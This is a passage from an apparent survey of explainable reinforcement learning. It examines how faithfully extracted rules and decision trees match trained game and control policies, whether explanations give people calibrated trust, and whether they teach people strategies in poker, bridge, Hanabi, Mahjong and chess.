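The averages are (−1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 and (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6)/3 = −1/18. The first player does slightly worse with a king, because the student never pays to see it, but more than makes up the difference with the other two cards. The student's exploitability is 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 of a chip per hand.

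The other measures give little or no warning:

| Measure | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the teacher's likeliest move | 100% |
| Difference in return against an equilibrium first player | 0 |
| Mismatch in action probabilities | 1/3 in two information sets, 0 in the other four |
| Exploitability | 2/9 of a chip per hand |

The difference in return is zero because an equilibrium first player bluffs and calls just often enough that the student gets the same expected result from calling or folding with a queen, and from bluffing or checking with a jack. The worst-case limit is also correct here, since with ε = 0 it implies no loss against that opponent. But testing the student against the teacher's usual opponents would not reveal its weakness.

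Low exploitability doesn't show that the rules closely match the policy either. The first player in Kuhn poker has many equilibrium strategies. One opens by betting with every king and with a third of jacks, while another always opens with a check. Both lose at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, however well the opponent plays, but rules that describe one would give the wrong opening move for the other whenever it holds a king.

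### Situations missing from the records

A student can match the teacher's recorded probabilities exactly and still play differently in situations the recorded games leave out. Suppose the teacher always plays second, against an opponent who always opens with a check. The teacher never faces a bet, so the records don't show how it would respond to one. A student could copy every recorded probability, including the bluffs, and still call half of all bets regardless of its card.

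The first player's best reply is to bet every hand. This gains an average of half a chip per hand overall, with average results of −1/2 with a jack, 1/2 with a queen and 3/2 with a king. This student is easier to exploit than the one that never bluffed, although it matches the teacher in every recorded situation.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that the problem is general. If equilibrium play never reaches some states, a student can match the experts' visited states and moves exactly and still be highly exploitable. In the paper's worst cases, an opponent's possible gain grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as does the largest possible difference in return. An exact match is enough only if the experts' play reaches every state.

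Bergerault and colleagues can bound exploitability using the copying error alone if each expert's strategy is best whatever the others do. Some poker choices meet this condition, such as calling with a king when nobody can hold a better card, but the best bluffing rate depends on how often the opponent calls.

More data of the same kind may not help. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) found that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the error depends on how far a best-responding opponent can steer play towards situations that are rare in the data. In some games, the student stays exploitable even with unlimited data.

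The remedy is to ask the expert what it would do in specially chosen situations. Freihaut and colleagues give two algorithms that do this and prove limits on the number of questions they need. Halving the allowed exploitability raises the limit 16-fold for the algorithm that requires a way to calculate best responses and 256-fold for the one that doesn't. Both this work and that of Bergerault and colleagues assume that players see the full state, so the difficulty does not come from hidden information.

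Having the trained network is better than having only records of play when extracting rules, because the network can be run on any situation. In Kuhn poker, checking how it responds to a bet with each of the three cards would fill the gap. In a larger game, one could freeze the student, train a new opponent to beat it, and record what the teacher would do in the positions that arise against this opponent. The opponent's winnings would also be a lower bound on the student's exploitability.

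The same opponent should then play against the teacher. If it wins about as much, the teacher has a similar weakness, and the rules may have captured it. If it wins only against the student, the weakness probably came from the extraction.

### What rounding costs in Blackjack

Baugh and colleagues kept the action probabilities when they extracted Blackjack rules from their logic-like network, but rounding the network's weights still changed how it played. For each player, they counted the situations in which its most likely move differed from the one in a published table of good moves. All three players in this comparison chose moves at random according to their action probabilities.

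| Player | Average return | Games won | Likeliest move differs from the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | −0.057 | 42.84% | 15.87% |
| Logic-like network | −0.068 | 42.17% | 20.00% |
| Rules extracted from the logic-like network | −0.099 | 40.79% | 27.92% |

The loss from extracting rules (0.031) was almost three times the loss from using the logic-like network instead of an ordinary one (0.011). The extracted rules describe a noticeably weaker policy than the one training produced.

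These figures are comparisons with the published table, so they only indirectly measure how well the rules match the network. By subtraction, the rules and the network must differ on the most likely move in at least 7.9% of situations on average. The true figure could be higher, because some differences from the network may have brought the rules closer to the table, offsetting others that moved them further away.

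A policy's distance from the table is also a poor measure of how well it plays. When the ordinary network always played its most likely move, its average return was −0.045, slightly better than the table's −0.050, even though its moves differed from the table's in almost 16% of situations.

Averages can also hide rare failures. In the taxi game, which has 300 possible starting positions, Baugh and colleagues found that the rounded network failed to finish within the 200-step limit from an average of 3.3 positions, or about 1%.

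### Size against accuracy

A larger set of rules can match the policy more closely, but it eventually becomes too long for anyone to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) measured this trade-off for teams of simulated drones. Five drones search a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. Each drone detects targets only within two cells, so the drones also send each other messages. Farooq and Iqbal fitted a decision tree to each drone's policy.

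| Maximum questions per decision | Agreement with the network | Approximate questions in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.2% | – |
| 12 | 95.4% | – |
| 15 | 97.9% | 1,800 |
| 20 | 98.3% | 4,200 |

The last step more than doubled the size of the tree but improved agreement by only 0.4 percentage points. Even a tree with 1,800 questions can explain a single decision, because a person follows only one path of at most 15 questions. But few people could read the whole tree and predict what the drone would do in general. Farooq and Iqbal suggest extracting branches of 8 to 15 questions that lead to likely collisions, so that an auditor can check the most dangerous decisions.

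Giving the trees better features improved the match more than making them larger did. With the same limit of 15 questions per decision, trees that used only the drones' raw observations agreed with the network 78.2% of the time. Adding features such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones within range raised agreement to 97.9%. As with the rules for DoorKey and Minesweeper, the close match is partly due to the people who chose the features.

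Without a suitable vocabulary, accurate rule lists can become very long. Halving the disagreement along one of Garrido-Merchán's slanted boundaries requires doubling the number of intervals for each measurement, which multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by 8 with four measurements and by 128 with eight. In his experiments, the most detailed lists for LunarLander, which has eight measurements, had about 300 rules but still agreed with the teacher only about 78% of the time.

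A mission can last 200 steps, so even with 97.9% agreement, the tree and the network would disagree about 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 times per drone. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the network's chance of an accident exceeds the tree's by at most this number. A probability can't exceed 1, so this limit is useless for much the same reason as the limit of 1,000 in the earlier example.

A mathematical model built from the trees predicted that the drones would collide in 0.3% of missions and find all three targets in 43.8%. When the networks were tested directly, the figures were 0.2% and 48.2%. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when a collision was close, while 68% occurred when several drones were near each other. The trees are therefore a better guide to the drones' safety than to their teamwork.

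### Does a better player still explain its teacher?

Extracted rules sometimes perform better than the policy. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated power grid by switching connections at its 14 substations. They then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves and a forest of 100 larger trees to the network's decisions, and tested each controller in 100 episodes of up to three weeks of simulated time.

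| Controller | Agreement with the network's likeliest action | Average reward | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree earned 23.3% more than its teacher network. The forest did almost exactly as well as the tree, although it agreed with the network far less often. The agreement figures need a baseline, because the network relied heavily on two of its 219 actions. A student that always chose the more common of the two might agree with it quite often.

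Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the students did better partly because the network was not fully trained and sampled its actions at random, so it sometimes picked a poor one. The students always make the same choice in the same situation. Running the network with only its most likely actions could test this explanation. If its reward rose to about 5,580, the tree might still be a fair description of those actions. If its reward stayed lower, the tree must depart from them in situations that matter, because by the performance-difference identity, a student that agrees with a fixed teacher in every state the teacher visits gets exactly the same return.

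The tree and the network also seem to use different information. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of each input and measured how much this affected each controller. The network depended most on how heavily loaded the power lines were, while the tree depended most on how the grid's parts were connected. These two kinds of input may be correlated, which would let the tree predict many of the network's actions from inputs the network hardly uses. An engineer could therefore use the tree as a good guide to running this grid, but it would probably give the wrong reasons for the network's decisions.

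Garrido-Merchán's edited rules show the same conflict. For the partly trained teachers, the finished rules agreed with the original policy only about 71% of the time. The edits can still help identify the teacher's weaknesses. When an edit raises the return, it reveals a weakness in the rules, and the teacher's own move in that situation shows whether the teacher shared it.

In DoorKey, the Prolog rules agreed with the teacher in 90.7% of situations, compared with about 98.7% for trees that used the same relations, but they worked just as well on grids of other sizes. Garrido-Merchán concludes that agreement on the training grid is the wrong measure for this task. That is reasonable if the goal is a program that can open doors. As an account of what the network learned, though, the rules are still wrong in nearly one situation in ten, however well they work on larger grids.

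In a hidden-information game, a student can earn more than its teacher because it failed to copy part of the teacher's strategy. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker bets with kings and never bluffs. When the equilibrium teacher holds a queen and faces a bet, it calls one time in three and loses 4/3 of a chip on average. A student that always folds the queen to a bet loses only one chip. Against this opponent, the student looks better than the teacher, but its rules leave out the calls that stop other opponents from bluffing.

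## Do explanations give people well-founded trust in the policy?

An explanation can increase people's trust in a policy without giving them good grounds for it. For example, the extracted Kuhn poker rule "always fold the queen to a bet" is short and sounds prudent, so someone who read it might trust the policy more, even though the policy calls with the queen one time in three.

### Stated trust, reliance and calibrated trust

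Stated trust is the trust people report, usually by rating their agreement with statements such as "I trust the AI" from 1 to 5. One rating can combine several judgements, so *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) asked separately about an assistant's competence and its predictability. People tried three assistants in a NASA task simulation. They generally placed the most trust in the one fine-tuned to its users, but also reported the highest workload with it.

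Reliance is behavior, such as people following an agent's advice when they could decide for themselves. It can differ from stated trust, because people may follow an agent they distrust if checking its advice takes too much effort.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the agent's reliability. How much someone should rely on an agent also depends on their own ability. If an agent is right 70% of the time, following it helps only people who would be right less often on their own. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) centers on this comparison. Its participants made decisions based on people's profiles rather than playing games, and one group worked without AI. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy above 80%, which gave them a reason to rely on the AI only when it helped.

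To measure calibration, a study must include unreliable agents. This invented example shows average trust ratings for two kinds of explanation.

| Agent | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Unreliable | 3 | 4 | 2 |

A makes people trust every agent more, while B helps them tell a good agent from a bad one. A study that tested only the reliable agent would find A and B equally good.

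A study also needs false explanations, such as a saliency map from a different agent. If false explanations raise trust as much as true ones, people are responding to the presence of an explanation, not its content.

Hidden information makes calibration harder because good decisions often lose. In the earlier Kuhn poker example, calling a bet with the queen loses three times in four, yet it does exactly as well as folding on average. People who watch a few hands may distrust a good policy or trust a bad one that got lucky, so researchers have to measure reliability over many deals.

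### Can people identify an agent's goal?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether explanations help people work out what an agent has learned to do. They trained four agents to play Ms Pacman, each with a different reward. One earned reward by eating dots, another by eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third by surviving. The fourth lost points for every moment it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life quickly.

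Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four types of explanation. Each question showed a situation with an explanation of one agent's behaviour. Participants chose which of four goals the agent had, and said how confident they were. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. They judged the trained policies themselves, not simpler models fitted to them.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating of own understanding (1–5) |
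|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 56.8% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 36.7% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 27.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 23.9% | 3.23 |

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Across all four explanations, they were confident or very confident in 859 of 1,600 answers, and 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest. Confidence was clearly linked to accuracy only for the videos. Participants did little better than guessing with the one-sentence descriptions but thought they understood them almost as well as the videos, so a satisfaction survey alone would have shown little difference between the two.

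The agent that tries to lose a life is a useful test of whether people's trust is well founded, since nobody who wanted to win should trust it. With saliency maps, participants most often guessed that it was trying to eat dots. Even with videos, they recognized its goal only 45 times out of 100. They did slightly better with the reward forecasts, probably because this was the only agent whose forecasts included negative rewards.

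The test favours explanations that show what happens over time. A saliency map covers a single decision, and agents with different goals may make the same moves for a while. The videos also came close to showing the agent play. The study had no group without explanations, so the low scores don't show that saliency maps made people worse at the task. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing.

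Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies that also used agents with different rewards and found the same combination of high confidence and poor performance. Such tests are still uncommon. Only 16 of the 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning in a survey cited by Towers and colleagues included user studies.

### More trust in an agent that keeps failing

Explanations can help people a great deal when they answer the questions people have. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) explained why an agent that saw only a small area around itself failed to make coffee in a simple world similar to Minecraft.

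Their explanations use two models trained alongside the policy. A forward model predicts the next scene from the current one and an action. A reverse model predicts the previous scene from the action and the scene that followed it. Suppose a user expected the agent to use the stove. The forward model predicts the result of using it, and from that result the reverse model generates the scene that should have come before. If the generated scene contains a stove where the real kitchen has none, the missing stove may explain the failure.

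Singh and colleagues randomly assigned 70 people to two groups. Both groups watched videos of the agent failing in four altered kitchens and saw four snapshots from each attempt. One group, with 37 people, also saw pictures of what the agent had expected. Participants then chose the cause of each failure from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

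| Change to the kitchen | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This is good evidence that the explanations improved understanding. The group with explanations also took no longer to answer and reported less mental effort.

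That group also reported more trust, although the agent had failed in every scenario. It failed because Singh and colleagues had trained it in a fixed kitchen and then changed the kitchen, so someone who understood this could reasonably trust it to work when everything was in its usual place. Alternatively, the explanations could have made people trust a bad agent. It is also unclear what people were rating, because one of the trust questions was whether they were wary of "the tool", which could mean the explanations.

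One could separate these possibilities by showing people new kitchens, some changed and some not, and asking whether the agent would succeed in each. If the explanations improved calibration, people would expect success only in the kitchens where the agent succeeds.

The participants judged the policy from the reverse model's predictions. That model learns which scenes usually come before others, so the policy might not choose the expected action in the scene it pictures. Running the policy on that scene would check this.

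### Experts and a causal model

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, explained an agent that plays MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which both players see the whole board. Their explanations come from a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the policy. The researchers fitted statistical models to the agent's recorded games to estimate, for example, how having more barracks affects the number of ranged units. The result is a diagram with arrows between types of unit. They point out that the diagram describes the agent's behaviour, not its internal reasoning.

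Eight people with long experience of strategy games predicted what would happen a few steps later in a game. Each answered different questions with and without the diagrams. When people didn't have the diagrams, they could look back at earlier positions and see Shapley values. All eight answers with the diagrams were correct, compared with four of eight without.

The sample is too small to show much. If each expert answered one question in each condition, four did better with the diagram and none did worse. Even if the diagrams made no difference, all four differences would favor the same condition one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory.

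On average, the experts rated the diagrams 4.38 out of 5 for confidence that the agent would act as explained, 4.00 for being able to anticipate its moves, and 4.75 for consistency with its strategy. The study did not collect these ratings without the diagrams, so it can't show that the diagrams increased trust. It also didn't include a false diagram, so it can't show whether the experts would have trusted an inaccurate explanation less.

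One expert's reaction shows why a false diagram would be useful. Two arrows suggesting that heavy units reduced the number of ranged units and vice versa puzzled the expert, who accepted them as a clear and valid trade-off after the experimenter explained them. But in an example diagram of the agent's overall strategy, the arrows between these two unit types disappeared when Zhang and colleagues required stronger statistical evidence. The trade-off may still be real, but an expert's agreement is weak evidence for it if a good explanation can make even a doubtful arrow seem sensible.

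### Predicting a decision tree instead of the policy

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) tested how well people could follow a decision tree fitted to a Ms Pacman policy. The researchers built the tree from 36 situations on the border between two moves. In four trials, 30 people trained in reinforcement learning saw a game situation and the tree, and worked out which move the tree would make. At the end, they rated their trust in the tree once, from 1 to 5.

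A person can get the right answer in this task without learning anything about Ms Pacman, just by comparing numbers and following the tree's branches. The tree uses 16 numerical features that a network computes from the screen, and its first test is whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283. Nobody knows what feature 12 means in the game, which Qian and Zhao acknowledge as a limitation.

The correct answer was also the tree's move, so a participant could score perfectly even if the policy would have moved differently. The study therefore measures whether people can follow the tree and whether they say they trust it. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method preserves human understanding and trust, but their main text gives no figures for either accuracy or trust. With only one tree and one rating per person, the study could not have measured whether trust was calibrated.

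*ReShap*, a later paper that shares both authors, repeats this design with 50 participants and presents the answers and trust ratings in charts. Its questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. But the tree they are supposedly based on tests feature 13 first, so nobody could answer them using that tree. The values do fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, which tests features 12, 4 and 2. The participants may therefore have been rating the older tree, in which case their ratings are not evidence about the new one.

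Both papers also describe a task in which people watch clips of the original policy and the surrogate and rate their trust in each. This would be a better test, especially if one of the two played much worse, because people with calibrated trust should then trust the weaker one less.

### Learned and rule-based partners in Hanabi

None of these studies used a game in which another player holds hidden cards. Researchers have studied people's opinions of AI partners in Hanabi, but they did not give the participants explanations.

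In 2021, Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with learned and rule-based agents. One of the learned agents, Other-Play, had done well with other AI agents, but people rated it poorly. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) also reports that people considered rule-based agents better teammates, although the latest learned agents had become slightly stronger. At that time, the best rule-based agent averaged 15 out of 25 when playing with people, while pairs of people on one website averaged 17.

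*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, supports the finding that a higher score is not enough to make people like a partner. In the study, 241 people played with a selection of eight agents. Five were learned, two followed hand-written strategies and one moved at random. The researchers measured each agent's behaviour in games with other AI agents, then compared these measurements with people's opinions of the agents.

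The score that a person and an agent achieved together only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. Better predictors included how varied the agent's actions were, how well it played with unrelated AI agents, and how often it made obviously good or bad moves, such as playing or discarding a card known to be playable. With only eight agents, a single unusual one, such as the random agent, could strongly affect these correlations. Still, Siu and colleagues suggest that agents should avoid moves that people perceive as irrational, even if those moves don't lower the score.

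Predictability may explain part of this. When a partner makes a strange move in Hanabi, a person can't easily tell whether it is a mistake or a signal in an unfamiliar convention. Bard and colleagues found that learned agents from separate training runs have the same trouble with each other. SmartBot, one of the rule-based agents in the 2025 study, uses conventions common among people. People might prefer such an agent because they already know its conventions.

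In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), each of 94 participants played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent derived from human play, and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. Comparing the two agents with a human partner helps show whether people object to the learned agent's play or would have similar complaints about any partner.

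These experiments can't show whether readable rules increase trust, because the players saw only the agent's moves and never read the rules it was built from. A learned agent with familiar conventions could be easier to play with than a rule-based agent with strange ones.

A test of explanations should keep the agent the same and change only what people are told about it. One group could play with a learned agent without a guide, a second with an accurate guide to its hints, and a third with a guide to a different agent. If the accurate guide improved both trust and team scores while the wrong guide improved neither, people would be using the information in the accurate guide. If both guides raised trust equally, people would be trusting the agent just because it came with a guide.

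### Do readable rules deserve trust?

The argument for readable rules is that people who can work out what a player will do have good grounds for trusting or distrusting it. This is convincing if the rules replace the network as the player, but much weaker if the network keeps playing and the rules only describe it.

*ReShap* includes a decision tree for LunarLander that would be easy to trust because its rules use things a person can picture, such as how fast the spacecraft is falling. The tree matched one network's moves in 78.0% of situations but earned only 45.6% of that network's return. Someone who had seen the network land safely would be wrong to expect the same from the tree, however sensible its rules looked.

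One of Qian and Zhao's trees for Road Runner played slightly better than the network it was meant to explain, but chose the same move in only 54.7% of situations. A person who understood this tree perfectly would get full marks in their comprehension test but be wrong about the network's next move almost half the time.

With hidden information, unfaithful rules can also make people wrongly certain about the cards. In Kuhn poker, the policy sometimes bluffs by betting with the jack, but the extracted rules include no bluffs. Someone who holds the queen and has read those rules will take a bet from the policy as proof that it has the king.

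One argument for extracted rules is that, unlike most explanations, they can be executed and audited. If a program plays by the rules in place of the network, anything a person correctly infers from the rules is true of how the program plays. However, the program may play worse than the network or be easier to exploit, as it is with the rules that never call for a bluff.

If the network keeps playing, one can run the network and the extracted rules on the same positions and list every disagreement. An auditor can also search the rules for dangerous decisions, as Bastani and colleagues did when their checker found a flaw in a decision tree for Pong, and then test whether the network has the same flaw. These checks are much harder with a saliency map because it doesn't specify what the policy will do in other situations.

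This reply is right, but it makes the audit the reason for trust. Someone who has only read the rules doesn't know whether they match the network, and the studies of decision trees gave participants no way to find out. Readable rules still help after an audit, because a person can look at where they disagree with the network and judge which disagreements matter. In a hidden-information game, the audit also has to cover both mixed strategies and the positions that a new opponent might create.

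Kuhn poker would be a good game for testing whether people use such an audit. Participants could receive either accurate rules or the rules that never bluff, with or without a list of situations where the rules and the policy differ. They would then bet small amounts of money on the policy's next action. If the audit makes their trust better calibrated, participants given both the inaccurate rules and the list should bet less on the rules' predictions in the listed situations and continue to bet on the rest.

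## Have explanations taught people new strategies?

People can learn when to trust a policy without getting any better at the game themselves. Teaching them a new strategy is a more ambitious goal, and a claim to have done it should pass four tests:

- Players did not already know the strategy.
- The explained system really uses it.
- People can apply it in situations they have not seen before.
- They play better when they apply it.

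A strategy can fail some of these tests and still be worth knowing. The "1–2" pattern in Minesweeper is useful and easy to apply, but players already know it. An explanation may also describe a strategy that the system doesn't use. That strategy may still be good advice, but people haven't learned it from the system.

### Poker rules from solved games

In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2016) looked for poker rules simple enough to remember. They learned the rules from computed equilibria, not from a policy trained for reward. In their simplified game, each player puts in 50 cents and receives one of ten cards. The first player can bet up to $3, and the second calls or folds. The chance of receiving each card varies from game to game, much as earlier betting in a real hand makes some cards more likely than others.

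They solved 100,000 games with random card probabilities and fitted decision trees to 64,000 of the solutions. From a tree with four levels of questions, they derived two rules:

- **The 80–20 rule:** if your hand beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's possible hands, check or make an extremely small bet.
- **The all-in rule:** if your hand beats 95% of the opponent's possible hands, and at least 10% of those hands are strong, bet everything.

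Neither rule covers bluffing. The tree predicts a single bet size for each hand, so it can't represent a player who sometimes checks and sometimes bets with the same weak hand. Ganzfried and Yusuf warn that a player who bets one size with weak hands and another with strong ones is very easy to exploit, but they leave measuring exploitability to later work.

Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, studied how often to call a bet. Many strong players already used the minimum defence frequency (MDF), which is the calling rate that makes a hopeless bluff break even. For a bet b into a pot P, it is

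MDF = P / (b + P).

In Kuhn poker, a player bets one chip into a pot of two, so the opponent must call 2/3 of the time to keep bluffs from being profitable. The equilibrium strategy matches this. When a player bluffs with the jack, the opponent is equally likely to hold the king or the queen, and calls always with the king and one time in three with the queen, which averages to 2/3.

The MDF ignores how strong the bettor's hands are likely to be. Ganzfried and Chiswick therefore added the range advantage (RA), the bettor's chance of having the better hand before either player's card is known, with ties counting half. They solved 100,000 random ten-card games for each of three bet sizes and fitted formulas to the equilibrium calling rates. They recommend this one:

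calling rate = min(MDF, MDF − 0.5 × RA + 0.25)

Suppose the opponent bets the size of the pot and has a range advantage of 0.8. The MDF is 0.5, so the rule gives 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.35, and the player should call with 35% of their possible hands.

| Formula | Mean squared error | Its square root, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MDF | 0.0086 | 9.3 |
| MDF with fitted coefficients | 0.0068 | 8.2 |
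| Recommended rule | 0.0032 | 5.7 |
| Quadratic formula with six coefficients | 0.0015 | 3.8 |

The recommended rule reduces the squared error of the MDF by 63%. Ganzfried and Chiswick preferred it to the more accurate quadratic formula because a person can remember it and use it during a game.

The rule is a new combination of two ideas that players already had. The solver computes each equilibrium directly rather than using the rule, which only approximates the results. The arithmetic is easy, but a player has to estimate the range advantage at the table. Neither poker study tested its rules on people. The 63% refers to errors in the calling rate, not to money, and the right rate doesn't help a player who calls with the wrong hands.

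### When to bid in bridge

In bridge, two pairs of partners hold an auction, in which each pair can commit to winning a certain number of tricks, and then play the cards. In work from NukkAI, a company in Paris, Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020) studied one auction decision for which experts had not agreed on a precise rule. The paper is titled *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model*.

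West opens with a bid of four spades, which usually shows at least seven spades and few high cards. North doubles, which raises the stakes and shows a strong hand. East passes. North's partner, South, can pass and try to defeat West's contract, or bid for a contract of their own.

Ventos and colleagues generated 1,000 hands for South and, for each one, 1,000 full deals consistent with the other players' bids. A program calculated the result of each plausible contract on every deal, assuming that every player could see all the cards. The researchers then labelled each hand "pass" or "bid", depending on which gave the better average result. After they removed 39 unclear cases, 961 hands remained, with 623 labelled "pass" and 338 labelled "bid". The strategy therefore came from a simulation, not from a policy trained for reward.

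They fitted trees and rules that could use relations such as "the hand has at least six cards in some suit". Their first tree was right 83.7% of the time on new hands. Removing two types of very specific condition from the vocabulary raised this to 89.8% and more than halved the tree's size.

Bridge experts then studied one of the smaller trees, which had 15 nodes and was still hard to read. They removed conditions with little support, merged overlapping ranges and wrote five rules. An ace counts as 4 points, a king 3, a queen 2 and a jack 1. South should bid with any of the following, and otherwise pass:

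1. No spades.
2. At least six cards in another suit, or at least 16 points.
3. One spade, suit lengths of 5-4-3-1 or 5-5-2-1, and 6 to 15 points.
4. Two spades, suit lengths of 5-5-2-1, and 7 to 15 points.
5. Two spades, suit lengths of 5-4-2-2, and 11 to 15 points.

These rules were right for 90.6% of the 961 hands, whereas always passing would be right for 65%. The 90.6% isn't directly comparable with the figures for new hands, because the 961 include hands used to fit the original tree.

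Ventos and colleagues then repeated the learning using only the terms in the experts' rules. The table gives average accuracy on new hands.

| Model | Vocabulary | Accuracy | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Trimmed | 89.8% | 22 nodes |
| Rules | Trimmed | 85.6% | 16 rules |
| Tree | Experts' terms | 87.3% | 16 nodes |
| Rules, quick search | Experts' terms | 83.5% | 6 rules |
| Rules, thorough search | Experts' terms | 88.2% | 20 rules |
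| Random forest | Individual cards | 86.8% | 242 nodes per tree |

When the experts translated one of the rule sets from the thorough search, the result closely resembled their own five rules. This is some evidence that the five rules capture a real pattern in the labels, although using the experts' vocabulary made a resemblance more likely.

A bridge player could apply the five rules immediately, and they are more precise than anything the experts had agreed on. But the study doesn't report how well experts made this decision before they saw the rules, or whether anyone scored better afterwards. The rules also depend on the experts' specification of which hands West and North would bid this way. If North doubled with weaker hands, South's best choice could change.

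### Advice on priorities in Hanabi

In *Instructive artificial intelligence (AI) for human training, assistance, and explainability* (Kantack, Cohen and colleagues, 2021), the explanation is personal advice, such as "value this more and that less". The advice comes from a Hanabi agent that scores each possible move by adding up 12 weighted factors, such as the chance that the move plays a playable card. The researchers tuned the weights by trying different values in games between copies of the agent.

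They also tried to describe human play by choosing the weights themselves, but had to change them considerably before the agent could predict a person's moves. They concluded that players misjudge their own priorities. A player who doesn't know how much they value safe discards can't make much use of advice to value them at 0.8, but may be able to follow advice to value them more than they do now.

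A program finds the smallest change to the agent's weights that would bring its choices closer to the person's recorded moves. It then gives the person the opposite change as advice, limited to the few weights that matter most.

Kantack and colleagues mention improving human performance in their abstract, but the experiment they report trained a program, not people. They copied the agent, raised its weight for safe discards from 0.8 to 10, and had the copy follow the instructions repeatedly. After 40 rounds, the copy's choices matched 68% of the recorded decisions. According to the main text, one of the researchers made these 376 decisions, so the copy was learning to play more like a person, although a figure caption gives the original agent as the target.

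The result shows that the instructions can bring one set of choices closer to another when a program follows them exactly, but a person might misunderstand them or overcorrect. Some weights that started at the target value drifted away from it, because different weights can lead to the same choices. Advice to value something less may therefore change a player's moves in the right direction without describing what the agent values.

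### Two styles of Mahjong

*Mxplainer* fits 80 pattern preferences to a player's recorded moves, and these can also be used to compare playing styles. Each number combines how much the player likes a scoring pattern with how hard the pattern is to complete, so players can only be meaningfully compared on the same pattern.

The strongest AI on Botzone had much higher fitted preferences than the one human player for Thirteen Orphans, Seven Pairs, and Lesser Honors and Knitted Tiles, and a much lower one for Melded Hand. Li and colleagues compared such differences in preference with the players' actual winning hands. Eight major patterns differed in frequency by at least one percentage point between the two players, and for seven of them, the player who used the pattern more also had the higher fitted preference. The exception was Fully Concealed Hand, which the AI used more often despite a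 lower fitted preference.

A student of the game could have found most of these differences by counting winning hands. The differences also don't show which style is better, because the AI might do well with Seven Pairs thanks to other skills that the human lacks. The study didn't test whether a person would win more by aiming for Seven Pairs more often, which is what matters for teaching.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

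The best evidence that people can learn a strategy found inside a trained network comes from chess, which has no hidden information. AlphaZero learned chess by reinforcement learning and plays far better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the network's activations for ideas that grandmasters might not know.

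AlphaZero compares possible continuations before it moves. The researchers took a continuation it preferred and one it rejected, and searched for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, that satisfies

v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every step t.

Here z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the network's activations t moves into the preferred and rejected continuations. Each such vector is a candidate concept, and positions where the same inequality holds are examples of it.

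The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two steps. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some examples of each concept and tested it on others. They kept only the concepts that this version initially lacked but could learn, which eliminated 97.6%. They then tested whether each remaining concept's vector could be reconstructed better from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This was not the case for 27.1% of the remaining concepts, which they rejected.

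Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They tried a set of puzzles, saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
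| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

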